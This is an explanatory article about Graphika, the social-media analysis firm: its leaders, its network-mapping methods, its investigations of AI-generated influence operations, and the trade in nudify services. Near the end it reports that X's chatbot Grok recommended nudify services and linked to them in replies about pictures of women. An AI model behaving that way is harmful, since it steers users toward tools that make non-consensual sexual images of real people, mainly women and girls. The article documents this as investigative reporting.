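# Graphika: its leaders and its investigations of AI-generated influence operations

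## Who has led Graphika, and how does it investigate?

Graphika is a New York company that maps communities on social media and investigates influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. The social scientist John Kelly founded it in 2013. It sells software and analysts' reports that show which groups are discussing a subject online, how a claim spreads between those groups, and whether the accounts pushing it are what they appear to be. It also publishes some of its investigations.

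Those customers include platforms where the operations take place. In a press release, Graphika (2021) named Facebook, Pinterest and the IT firm T-Systems as customers. *Graphika Inc*, a profile on the recruitment site Hired, adds the US Air Force and the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Much of the business is unrelated to elections. In September 2026, the website menu accompanying Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* listed scam detection, brand management and crisis communications, for industries including retail, banking, government and defence.

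### Kelly, from blog maps to the Senate

Kelly holds four degrees from Columbia University, most recently a doctorate in communications. Before graduate school he was an artist who used computers for sound design, according to mathbabe's notes on his guest lecture, *Columbia Data Science course, week 9* (2012). His dissertation showed how to map fast-growing blogger communities from the links between authors, according to LittleSis' *Graphika*. He then co-founded Morningside Analytics, a small firm that drew such maps for think tanks and political organisations.

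Kelly argued in the 2012 lecture that opinion research looks at the wrong unit. A survey treats people as separate cases with attributes such as age or party. He pointed to the polls that the US government paid for in Afghanistan. The country's future, he said, depended less on what individuals thought than on who held power and what those people thought. To learn that, a researcher needs to know how people are connected.

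The early maps gave some support to this. Zuckerman (2008), in *John Kelly and mapping blogosphere links*, described a talk in which Kelly showed the Iranian blogosphere dividing into poets, secular reformists living abroad, and religious conservatives. Outsiders mostly knew only the reformists. When Kelly mapped Iran again in 2011, mathbabe reports, he found much the same clusters, though only 15% of the blogs had been there in 2008. This persistence matters for covert campaigns too, because a platform can delete an operation's accounts while the audience they targeted remains.

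According to LittleSis, Kelly raised money from angel investors in 2013 and turned the method into a company. Research grants paid for part of the work. In *Explorers of the cybersocial terrain* (2019), a sponsored profile published by Built In NYC, Chris Cotter, then head of technology, said that a "Labs" team did grant-driven research and his engineers built the results into products.

Kelly helped the Senate Intelligence Committee investigate Russian interference in the 2016 US election. According to its report, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, the committee asked two outside groups to analyse data from the social media companies. Kelly and Philip Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute led one group, and Renée DiResta of the security firm New Knowledge led the other. Both groups studied the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg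 organisation whose staff posed as Americans online.

The Oxford and Graphika researchers worked for seven months under a non-disclosure agreement. In *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, Howard, Ganesh and colleagues analysed 67,502 Facebook posts from 81 pages, 116,205 Instagram posts from 133 accounts, and almost 8.5 million tweets from 3,822 accounts. They found that unpaid posts reached far more people than the advertisements that had dominated early press coverage. The IRA had urged African American voters to boycott the election or follow the wrong voting procedures, and encouraged voters on the extreme right to be more confrontational. The 20 most-liked Facebook pages drew 99% of all engagement. IRA posting on Facebook and Instagram rose substantially after the election.

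Howard and colleagues write in their summary that over 30 million users shared IRA posts. Their data section supports only a weaker claim, that users shared the Facebook posts just under 31 million times, and they add there that Facebook's data could not show how much of the activity came from unique users. The project also did not test Graphika's ability to find a hidden operation, because the platforms had already identified the accounts. Testifying on 1 August 2018, Kelly (2018), in *Briefing for the United States Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, called detecting such efforts before they have had their effect "a formidable challenge".

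The Oxford team published the study on 17 December 2018 (Oxford Internet Institute, *The IRA and Political Polarization in the United States*, 2018). When the Senate Intelligence Committee released its own volume on 8 October 2019, it wrote that it supported both groups' findings (*Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media*, 2019).

Kelly no longer runs the company day to day. Graphika's *The Team* lists him as founder and executive chairman, and Guyte McCord as chief executive. The exact date of the change is unclear. TIME's *Graphika*, an entry in the magazine's 2023 list of influential companies, still named Kelly as chief executive. The earliest datable page that names McCord as chief executive has a banner for the 2026 football World Cup, which places it around the middle of that year. McCord comes from the commercial side of technology. He spent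 a decade at Intuition, an Irish firm that serves banks, energy companies and government agencies, according to The Conference Board's *Guyte McCord*.

### François and Nimmo

Two former executives, Camille François and Ben Nimmo, did much to shape the public investigations. François had been principal researcher at Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on security threats. By December 2018 she was at Graphika, where she co-authored the Senate study, and by June 2019 she was the company's chief innovation officer. After leaving that post she chaired its advisory board, according to an undated Knight First Amendment Institute biography, *Camille François*. She also worked as senior director of trust and safety at the games company Niantic.

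François now teaches at Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA), according to Columbia SIPA's *Camille François*. She is also the founder and president of ROOST, a non-profit that builds free, open-source tools for online safety, such as software for detecting child sexual abuse material. ROOST launched in February 2025 with more than $28 million from philanthropies and technology companies. Its founding partners included OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox (Columbia SIPA, 2025).

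The Sun Journal traces Nimmo's career from journalism in the Baltic states to a job as a NATO press officer in 2011, and then to full-time study of influence operations after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. He co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He then became Graphika's first head of investigations, and in 2019 wrote its first report on Spamouflage, a large pro-China operation. Facebook hired him in February 2021 to lead its global threat investigations, and he moved to OpenAI in February 2024. He was still there as principal investigator in June 2026, when OpenAI (2026) advertised his talk on Chinese influence operations.

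As these careers show, the field is small, and people who investigate influence operations from outside the platforms have often gone on to do the same work inside them.

### How an investigation proceeds

Graphika's analysts start by collecting public activity from social networks, forums, blogs and video sites. The company says in *How It Works* that it does not access private accounts or direct messages. It then maps the public activity as a network, with each account or website as a point and each link, follow or mention as a line between two points.

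The next step is to group the points into communities. *System and Method for Attentive Clustering and Analytics* (Kelly, 2011), a patent application for Morningside, describes one way to do this. Software takes a set of authors and the things they linked to during a chosen period, and arranges them in a table with authors down the side and targets along the top. It then groups authors with similar linking histories into "attentive clusters", and targets that the same kinds of authors cite into "outlink bundles". Two authors who have never linked to each other can be in the same cluster if they link to similar things.

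Here is an invented example with six accounts and five websites. A 1 means that the account has linked to the site.

| Account | Gardening magazine | Seed shop | Football paper | Fan forum | National newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Accounts A, B and C form a gardening cluster, and D, E and F a football cluster. F once linked to the seed shop, but it belongs in the football cluster because it shares three targets with D and with E, and only two with A or B. The density between a cluster and a bundle is the number of links between them divided by the number that could exist. The gardeners have five of six possible links to the two gardening sites, a density of 0.83, while the football fans have one of six, a density of 0.17.

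Kelly's application also describes a "cluster focus index", a score for how far a cluster favours a target compared with authors in general. A simple version divides the share of the cluster that cites the target by the share of all accounts that do. All the gardeners cite the gardening magazine, compared with half of the six accounts overall, so their score is 2. Everyone cites the national newspaper, so both clusters score 1 and a link to it doesn't help place an account in either one. Real maps hold thousands of points, and the software arranges them by pushing every point outward and pulling linked points together. Analysts then read what each cluster publishes and name the cluster.

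The search for manipulation begins only at this stage. In his 2012 lecture, Kelly compared how bloggers shared Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech with how they shared a video from Mitt Romney's presidential campaign that attacked an opponent. A plain count of links could have made the Romney video look like a viral hit. On the map, links to King's speech appeared in spurts all over the blogosphere, while conservative bloggers had posted the Romney video in unison, which Kelly took as a sign of planning.

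Graphika later turned this kind of reading into measurements. *Methods and Systems for Identifying Markers of Coordinated Activity in Social Media* (Kelly, Barash and Deshpande, 2020) describes markers based on how accounts connect, when they post and how varied their subjects are. One marker, "day peakedness", is the share of a campaign's activity that falls on its busiest day. If a hashtag drew 200 posts in a month, 150 of them on one day, its peakedness would be 75%. Another marker compares the order and timing of different users' actions. A third scores the variety of topics. The inventors associate very low variety with fabricated campaigns, very high variety with spambots, and the range between with ordinary people.

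None of these markers is proof by itself. A real disaster also produces a one-day peak, a real protest movement may focus on a single issue, and genuine activists coordinate too, often openly. A patent application describes how a system should work, and analysts may not run every test in every case.

Investigators look for traces that distinguish accounts run by the same operator from accounts that only share a cause. For *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 Graphika report on services that make fake nude images, the analyst Matthew Patane searched website source code and the platforms' public advertising records. He linked one network of Facebook pages because their profiles listed the same phone number and many used the same stock photograph. Traces like these can show that certain assets (the accounts, pages, channels or websites that an operation uses) belong together. Identifying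 who runs them is a separate step, called attribution.

Graphika's analysts often organise their analysis with the ABC framework, which François introduced while at the company. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) separates manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. One example is "Jenna Abrams", an IRA persona (an invented identity presented as a real person) that more than 40 US journalists cited, according to Kelly's testimony. The actor was a Russian organisation, the behaviour was posing as an American woman on several platforms, and the content was her posts. A real American could lawfully have posted much the same opinions.

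François complained that different institutions each looked at only one letter. As the Annenberg Public Policy Center summarised it, US public debate focused on actors, technology companies on coordinated behaviour, and governments on content. Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC* reports that the transatlantic working group that released her paper concluded that policymakers should act against bad actors and deceptive behaviour, and avoid basing decisions on content that may be protected speech. The framework is harder to apply in practice when behaviour is visible from outside but the actor stays hidden, as often happens, because an investigator can be sure that accounts are fake without knowing who made them.

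To express that uncertainty, Graphika gives fixed meanings to its words. Patane prints the scale at the end of his report:

| Term | Probability that the hypothesis is correct |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Real chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

An attribution that analysts call "likely" may therefore have a 45% chance of being wrong. When they cannot estimate a probability, they may write that the evidence "suggests" something.

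Graphika rates confidence on a separate scale, based on its sources. High confidence means that it had several trusted sources and could fully corroborate them. Medium confidence means that it could not sufficiently corroborate the information, or that the information is open to more than one reading. Low confidence means that the source is untrusted or that the information has no independent corroboration. These definitions make the reports easier to compare, but they do not measure how often Graphika's "likely" judgements are right.

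### The dispute over independence

Graphika's *Our Story* describes the company's research as independent and lists Google and Stanford University among its academic and research partners. Graphika has sold services to Facebook and, according to Hired, to the US Air Force. In *Responses to Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators, Kelly (2018) credited federal research grants and Silicon Valley partnerships with helping the company build its detection methods, and asked that platforms continue to give researchers data. Graphika thus depends for income and evidence on some of the organisations whose conduct its work touches on.

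This kind of dependence does not determine what the company will publish. In the Senate study, Kelly, François and their Oxford co-authors bluntly criticized the platforms. They called Google's data by far the most limited and wrote that Facebook had chosen not to disclose the profiles and groups it had found.

The strongest criticism of Graphika concerns the Election Integrity Partnership, which it formed in 2020 with the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington and the DFRLab. The partnership's analysts tracked false claims about voting and reported some posts to the platforms. In November 2023, the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government accused the partnership of helping federal officials censor Americans, especially conservatives. They cited an email in which the DFRLab's director wrote that the group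 had formed at the request of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

Stanford replied that the idea had come from students who had interned at CISA, and that the platforms made their own decisions about posts. The partnership's final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), offers some support for the second point. The platforms labelled, removed or otherwise restricted 35% of the web addresses that the partnership reported, which suggests that they did not treat its reports as orders. This does not address the objection that a project in contact with government should not have been flagging lawful political speech at all.

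Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the federal government over its dealings with the platforms, and in July 2023 a district judge barred officials from working with the partnership to suppress protected speech. An appeals court struck out that part of the order two months later. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out the rest of the order by six votes to three because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to seek it. The justices did not rule on whether the government had violated the First Amendment.

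*Unheard Voice*, an August 2022 report by Graphika and Stanford, bears on a different charge, that such researchers expose only the West's adversaries. It described covert accounts, some with computer-generated faces, that had promoted the interests of the United States and its allies in the Middle East and Central Asia for almost five years. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, and Meta later linked the part of the network on its platforms to people associated with the US military. Publishing the report was awkward for Graphika, which has American defence customers, and its publication is good evidence against a simple pro-Western bias. It is weaker evidence of independence from the platforms, because Twitter and Meta supplied the data after removing the accounts. The report covers foreign-language propaganda, so it reveals little about whether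 Graphika treated American conservatives fairly in 2020.

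## What has Graphika found about AI-generated people and fake news outlets?

Until late 2022, the AI-generated material Graphika found in influence operations consisted of fake faces and misleadingly edited videos. Its analysts have since found AI-generated news presenters, news sites filled with machine-written summaries, and video channels hosted by invented experts.

### From fake faces to fake news anchors

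The faces came from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN pairs a program that produces images with one that is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. The resulting portraits show people who do not exist. They are useful for fake accounts because an investigator can often trace a stolen photograph with a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, but a newly generated face has no other copies.

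Nimmo, Eib and colleagues (2019), in *#OperationFFS*, examined a network of more than 900 pages, groups and accounts that the company Facebook removed from Facebook and Instagram on 20 December 2019. "FFS" stands for "Fake Face Swarm". DFRLab (2019), which co-wrote the report, called it the first large-scale use of AI faces known to the investigators, although only dozens of the accounts had them. The analysts found inconsistencies in the neckline and the colour compression on the profile of "Mary Keen", according to Good Morning America's *Facebook's latest takedown has a twist*.

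Investigators had evidence against the network besides its AI-generated faces. The operators had created some accounts in batches a few minutes apart and used a scheduling tool to post from them. Many of the groups discussed US politics but had managers in Vietnam. Facebook and outside researchers linked the network to The Beauty of Life, reportedly an offshoot of the Epoch Media Group. Epoch denied any connection in an email to the New York Times. Some of the network's apparent audience was also fake, as its Twitter accounts drew many retweets from accounts that Twitter later suspended.

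Graphika found the technique again in 2020 at PeaceData, a fake news outlet linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency and aimed at left-leaning voters in the United States and Britain. Analysts laid the profile pictures of six PeaceData "editors" over one another and found that the faces lined up more closely than real photographs would, according to The Next Web's *Russia's most notorious troll farm reportedly used deepfakes*. The operation had only 13 Facebook accounts and two pages. Some personas in *Unheard Voice*, the 2022 report on pro-Western accounts, had pictures in which a GAN face was edited onto a real model's body and set against an unrelated background. Graphika judged that this took too much work to use across a large operation.

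Graphika first saw a state-aligned operation use AI-generated video of invented people while following Spamouflage, a pro-China network that uses fake and hijacked accounts to flood platforms with identical videos, images and posts. In late 2022, some of its accounts shared two videos from an outlet called Wolf News, with a male and a female presenter. One video attacked the US government's record on gun violence, and the other stressed how much the world economy needed cooperation between China and the United States.

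According to Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, the analysts at first took the presenters for paid actors. This was a reasonable guess, because in 2021 they had studied an operation in Pakistan that hired commercial script readers for fake news reports. Using a reverse image search, they then found the same two people in marketing videos unrelated to China, in languages including Arabic, Romanian and Spanish. In an advertisement for freight brokers, the male presenter introduced himself as "Mr. Cruise" and said he was an avatar.

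Graphika traced the presenters to Synthesia, a British company that sells AI video software for marketing and training. Synthesia's website listed both as stock avatars, "Anna" and "Jason". Graphika concluded that someone had "almost certainly" made the presenters with Synthesia's software. Graphika could find the match because Synthesia offers the same avatars to many customers, whereas a GAN face is usually unique. For the same reason, the match did not show which customer had made the videos. Graphika tied the videos to Spamouflage through the accounts that promoted them.

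Synthesia stated on its website that it screened all content and did not tolerate political material. The company did not respond to questions about the case for The Record's article *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media*. Subscriptions started at $30 a month, and the software could produce a video in minutes. The operators made persuasive-looking presenters at almost no cost, but the scripts were full of grammatical errors and none of the videos got more than 300 views.

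Before the 2024 US presidential election, Spamouflage put more effort into individual characters. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) describes 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok that posed as Americans, along with a persona called Harlan Report. Harlan first claimed to be a military veteran in New York, then a 29-year-old Trump supporter, and finally a 31-year-old influencer in Florida. For a time, his profile picture was a likely AI-generated avatar that had appeared in a Spamouflage video attacking Joe Biden, which helped link the persona to Spamouflage.

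Most of these accounts attracted little attention from real users, but a Harlan Report video on TikTok mocking Biden reached 1.5 million views. The persona's videos were usually recycled footage from real news outlets with a caption on top, so AI probably contributed little to that video's success. Graphika attributes Spamouflage with high confidence to Chinese state-linked actors, and in 2023 Meta linked it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

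### A prompt left in the source code

In August 2025 Graphika reported on a network that used AI to build entire news outlets. The network had 11 web domains, ten of them active, and 16 accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Mastodon, Threads and X. Several domains had "amigo" in their names, which gave Graphika's report its title, *Falsos Amigos*. The sites looked like independent outlets for readers in Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe. Their articles, in English, French, Spanish or Vietnamese, were all summaries or translations of reports from CGTN, China's international state broadcaster.

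The operators hid the source badly. The sites' articles had the same publication times as the CGTN originals and linked to them in a "Reference(s)" box at the bottom. Some pictures still showed the CGTN logo.

They were just as careless with AI. The source code of four sites mentioned DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. On one of them, the logo's web address contained the prompt for it, which asked for a "vibrant and sleek logo design for a news website". Probably DALL-E put the prompt into the file name and nobody renamed the file before uploading it. Other prompts revealed the intended readers, including "children aged 8-16". The evidence that AI wrote the articles is less direct. Graphika rated it "very likely" that AI helped with most of the texts, citing frequent emojis and stock phrases such as "In today's fast-paced world", though people also write this way.

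Graphika also judged it very likely that the operators were in China. All 11 domains were registered there through Alibaba Cloud, and four of the five Facebook pages had a manager there. One site's security certificate named a state-owned company that CGTN and its parent broadcaster had set up. The name behind one Facebook advertisement matched the LinkedIn profile of a CGTN employee, but Graphika could not confirm that they were the same person. It therefore did not attribute the operation to a specific organisation, although the evidence pointed towards CGTN.

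The network bought advertisements but still found almost no audience. Its active Facebook pages had between 3,000 and 6,000 followers, but most posts drew hardly any reaction. Early posts on one page collected up to 2,000 likes each, but by late April 2025 each new post got only one, which suggests that the operators had paid for the earlier likes. Despite their lack of engagement, the network's posts on X appeared near the top of search results for certain Chinese topics, beside official Chinese accounts.

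### Did AI make influence operations better?

Three months later, *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) compared nine operations with predictions from the start of the generative AI boom. The predictions came from *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a joint paper by researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The researchers expected AI to lead to more actors and more outsourcing, make campaigns larger and more efficient, and make content more persuasive and harder to detect.

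Sadek and Fulde-Hardy used the ABC framework to sort their cases by whether AI mainly helped disguise the actor, scale up the behaviour or produce the content.

| Heading | Operation | AI-made material | Reported origin | Reported audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Doppelgänger | Material for copies of real news sites | Russian government and companies | Little beyond pro-Kremlin communities |
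| Actor | CopyCop | Rewritten news for fictional outlets | Moscow think tank and Russian military intelligence | Minimal engagement |
| Actor | Spamouflage | Faces and news anchors | Chinese law enforcement, according to Meta | Little, with rare exceptions |
| Behaviour | Falsos Amigos | Summaries, translations and logos | Very likely China | Almost none |
| Behaviour | Shadow Play | Voiceovers and thumbnails | Pro-China, operator unknown | 120 million views, 730,000 subscribers |
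| Behaviour | Sneer Review | Short posts and comments | Likely China | Only artificial amplification |
| Content | Operation Overload | Voices and videos of officials | Pro-Russia | Little outside its own network |
| Content | Operation Undercut | Cartoons and altered videos | Russia-aligned | No visible traction |
| Content | Pro-India celebrity channels | Imitated celebrity voices | Unknown | Rising views, few reactions |

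Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that the 2023 paper was right about speed and scale, but that expectations of more sophisticated and convincing campaigns had been "largely overstated". CopyCop alone set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Yet its operators sometimes left AI prompts in published articles, and other campaigns used profile pictures that still had an AI generator's watermark. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, described a system that used AI to tailor messages to individual users, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no convincing evidence of such a campaign in operation.

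The finding on quality is well supported for these nine cases. The finding on reach is harder to reconcile with Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels that told viewers China was beating the United States in technology and trade. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, had exposed the group two years earlier. ASPI's *Shadow Play* (2023) reports that the channels had published more than 4,500 videos and received just under 120 million views, or roughly 26,000 per video.

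Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount these figures because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. ASPI had also read the comments and had seen "signs of a genuine audience". It said that only further research by YouTube could show whether the views were real, manipulated or a mixture. Neither team had the platform's viewing data. A lack of comments is weak evidence, since most people who watch a video don't comment on it. ASPI found that one of the network's claims, that Iran had switched to a Chinese satellite navigation system, began to spread on X within hours.

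CopyCop's reach is also in dispute. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe engagement with its posts as minimal, but they also cite VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, which found that the operation had already gained very high visibility. Likes and shares on an operation's own posts don't count people who see its claims elsewhere.

Popularity is also the wrong measure for some campaigns, because engagement figures don't show when a dissident stops posting after being harassed. Darren Linvill, who studies Spamouflage at Clemson University, told the Associated Press during the 2026 US midterm campaign that it had no chance of tipping any real political conversation. He considered it more effective at suppressing speech, because its accounts frequently harass members of the Chinese diaspora (Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as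 US voters on X*).

*Cheap Tricks* is also hard to generalise from. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy call their cases a "representative sample" but do not explain how they selected them. They chose from operations that researchers had already exposed, and careless operations are easier to expose. The sample may therefore miss campaigns with fluent text and no leftover prompts.

The focus on known influence operations also leaves out AI-made political channels whose purpose is unclear, some of which have drawn large audiences. Four months before *Cheap Tricks*, DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) described partisan YouTube channels that had reached millions before the platform removed most of them. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) examined 26 English and Russian channels,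 some with synthetic newsreaders, that mixed real news about the war in Ukraine with invented events. One video falsely reported that the port of Mykolaiv had been completely destroyed.

Those 26 channels had almost two million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views. A single channel accounted for over a billion of the views. Some channels were years old and had probably changed hands or purpose in 2025, so part of their audience may date from before the AI videos. Even so, individual videos drew millions of views, which suggests that low-quality AI content can sometimes find a large audience.

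More than three years after co-writing the 2023 predictions, DiResta (2026) wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

### Three elections and 300 pundits

In 2026 Graphika compared operations aimed at elections in Bangladesh, Colombia and the Tibetan exile community within six weeks. It called AI "an essential part of the toolkit" in each. The evidence differs a good deal from case to case.

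Facebook users in Bangladesh shared fabricated videos before the general election of 12 February. One showed a retired Pakistani officer urging people not to vote for the Jamaat-e-Islami party, and another showed two police officers accusing candidates of financial crimes. Rumor Scanner, a local fact-checking organisation, identified both as AI-generated. Graphika did not name anyone as responsible.

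The Tibetan case involved an election for the exile administration in India. Graphika attributed a set of Tumblr accounts to Spamouflage with high confidence. These accounts published articles in English and Tibetan attacking candidates, while 103 coordinated accounts on X posted unflattering AI-generated cartoons of the candidates. Graphika inferred that the articles were written with AI because there was so much fluent text in a language with relatively few writers. The inference is plausible, and the case is perhaps the best example in Graphika's work of AI helping an operation target a group that it would once have needed scarce translators to reach.

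Before Colombia's parliamentary elections on 8 March, 176 fake accounts on X posted links about President Gustavo Petro, roughly one a minute around the clock. Some of the material attacked him and some supported him. Fragments of code in the posts suggested that the operators had automated them with Go, a common programming language. Graphika acknowledges that this is its only technical evidence, and says it believes AI makes such automation easier. Programmers wrote posting scripts long before chatbots could, so the case does not support the claim that AI was essential.

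The next investigation, *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026), found more than 300 assets on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites whose presenters posed as experts on world affairs, economics or investment. Over 150 of them used a recurring cast of invented people. More than 140 YouTube channels impersonated real people, including the American broadcaster Rachel Maddow and the retired US Army colonel Douglas Macgregor. Most of the YouTube videos had a label disclosing AI-generated or altered material, but the analysts saw no such labels on the other platforms.

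Viewers subscribed anyway, and some left comments and questions for the presenters. One persona appeared so often, on 154 channels, that social media users made it into a meme. This is in tension with what *Cheap Tricks* concluded eight months earlier, that AI content rarely reaches people outside an operation. By the time Graphika published its findings in July 2026, more than 200 of the YouTube channels were gone, and the available removal notices cited breaches of Google's or YouTube's rules.

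Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that the assets belonged to one network, but they thought the assets probably shared a system for producing content and that some probably existed to make money. Much of the commentary was factual, though hostility to the West and praise for China were recurring themes.

A profit motive makes attribution harder. Investigators look for matching faces, scripts and topics as signs of a common operator, but people who want advertising income copy whatever already draws viewers and may buy the same templates as their competitors. The 154 channels could therefore belong to one company or to dozens of imitators. "Jason" also appeared for both Wolf News and freight brokers, which had no link to each other.

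The political slant also becomes ambiguous, since a channel may praise China to serve Beijing or because such videos are popular. There is a similar business in American political videos. Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing* traced YouTube commentators who seemed to be unconnected critics of Democratic politicians, and found that they were actors reading formulaic scripts for a video company. One of their videos passed 474,000 views.

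In January 2026, Graphika's *Glass Onion* described 43 domains that posed as outlets such as the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Graphika linked their content to 30 Chinese marketing and public relations companies. The sites carried advertisements alongside Chinese state media articles, and Spamouflage accounts promoted some of the sites' attacks on the Falun Gong spiritual movement. Some of the firms had contracts with bodies tied to the Communist Party, but Graphika could not tell whether those clients knew the sites were fake.

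Payment and login records could settle many of these questions, but outside investigators rarely see them. DFRLab saw advertisements on the 26 war-news channels but could not determine whether the people running the channels received any of the money.

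## What has Graphika found about nudify services?

Graphika also investigates nudify services, which are websites, apps and chat bots that turn an uploaded photograph of a real person into a fake nude or pornographic image, usually for a fee. The results are synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (synthetic NCII), meaning sexual images made with AI without the consent of the person shown. The targets are mainly women and girls.

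Nudify services are marketed to attract customers rather than sway opinion, so they are not influence operations. Graphika's analysts study them with much the same methods because the services also rely on fake accounts and covert promotion.

### The trade in 2023

In *A Revealing Picture*, Lakatos (2023) described how synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) had moved from custom work on niche forums to an automated online business. He identified 34 providers whose websites received over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, according to the web traffic firm Similarweb. He also found 52 Telegram groups that gave access to such services, with at least a million users in total.

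Lakatos attributed the growth mainly to open-source diffusion models, image generators that anyone can download and adapt. Customers could run such a model themselves, but this took time and sometimes money, and a provider would do it for them. He presents this explanation as a judgement and does not test it against others. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, an investigation for the publication Indicator, later found evidence consistent with it. At least two large sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba releases openly.

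In the 2023 report, Lakatos measured spam for nudify services by counting posts and comments on Reddit and X that contained referral links, which reward the person who shares them when someone else uses the service. He found 1,280 in 2022 and over 32,100 in 2023, about 25 times as many.

The 2023 count did not cover a full year. The text gives it as "so far this year", and the chart ends in September. If the count stopped there too, the monthly average rose by a factor of 33, from about 107 posts to about 3,570. But Lakatos seems to have searched for links to services he knew of in 2023. Such a search would miss 2022 spam for services that had since closed, which would exaggerate the increase. It is also unclear how many providers the count covers, because the text refers to 34 websites and 52 Telegram channels, while the chart's caption refers to the websites of 72 providers.

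The figure measures promotion. It doesn't show how many images people made or how many victims they targeted, because a bot can post thousands of links without attracting a customer. Surveys come closer to measuring harm. Mantzarlis reports in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that one in five young people who answered a Save the Children survey in Spain said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude before they turned 18.

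### How the services make money

New users typically get a few free images and must then buy credits to make more. Some services call the credits "gems" or "desires", Patane found in Graphika's second report on the trade, published in March 2026. In 2023 Lakatos saw prices from $1.99 for one credit to $299 for a package that included access for other software. Prices have since fallen to as little as $1 an image, according to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and online abuse.

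The services also pay affiliates to find customers. Each affiliate gets a personal link and earns a share of what people spend after clicking on it. ISD found one site that offered up to 40%. Every service that Lakatos identified gave free credits to ordinary users whose links attracted someone new.

Under this arrangement, affiliates advertise the service, which pays them only when the advertising works. This helps explain why there is so much spam, and it means that a fake account may belong to the service, an affiliate or a contractor. One network of Facebook pages advertised four different services, which suggested to Patane that its operators worked for hire.

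One prominent service claims that its affiliates have earned $2.6 million, but Patane could not verify this. ISD reports the same figure for a site that pays affiliates up to 40% of what the customers they refer spend. If the claim is true, those customers have spent at least $6.5 million on the site. However, the service has a reason to exaggerate, because a large figure helps it recruit more affiliates.

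Patane did not test any of the services. ISD's researchers did not either, partly because any picture they uploaded might help train the models. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid exposing a real person. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the person in it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The services therefore seem to do what they advertise. Because the person did not exist, the test could not show whether any site can detect that someone has not consented.

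### Fake accounts and planted files

The largest network that Patane described was on X. About 45,000 accounts posted more than 74,000 times between April 2025 and February 2026 to promote one service, and every post followed one of 16 templates. The accounts averaged fewer than two posts each, so X would gain little by suspending any single one. Patane examined the ten accounts that posted most in the last week of February. They had almost no followers, and their posts drew little or no engagement. Five of them followed the service's own account, which had about 90,000 followers.

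Patane found four networks of Facebook pages that bought advertisements for nudify services between August 2025 and March 2026. The pages often had ordinary personal names, and some had GAN-generated portraits. Their advertisements avoided explicit terms and promised "spicy" or "naughty" videos beside partly covered pictures of women. Some of the advertised websites hid their purpose from automated checks. The problem extended beyond these networks. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram from 10 September 2025 until late that year.

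Other promoters planted PDF files advertising nudify services on dozens of university and government websites, including those of Harvard Business School and state agencies in California and New York. The files appeared in Google search results between August and October 2025. Patane judged that the promoters very likely chose these sites because search engines rank them highly. He also found 54 public chats on Blackbox.ai, an AI platform, in which someone had asked for promotional articles that would rank well in search results. Some of the requests were for articles about "teen safety", and the resulting texts contained links to a nudify service.

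Grok, the chatbot built into X, recommended nudify services and linked to their websites. Users replied to pictures of women, some of which Grok had made, and asked it which app had produced them or which was best. One user asked beneath a British government announcement about banning such tools. Patane could not tell whether the people asking were potential customers or promoters trying to get a link published.

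By contrast, when ISD asked six chatbots, including Grok, for a list of nudify apps, all six refused. Both findings can be right, because a chatbot that refuses a direct request may still answer a casual question about a particular picture.

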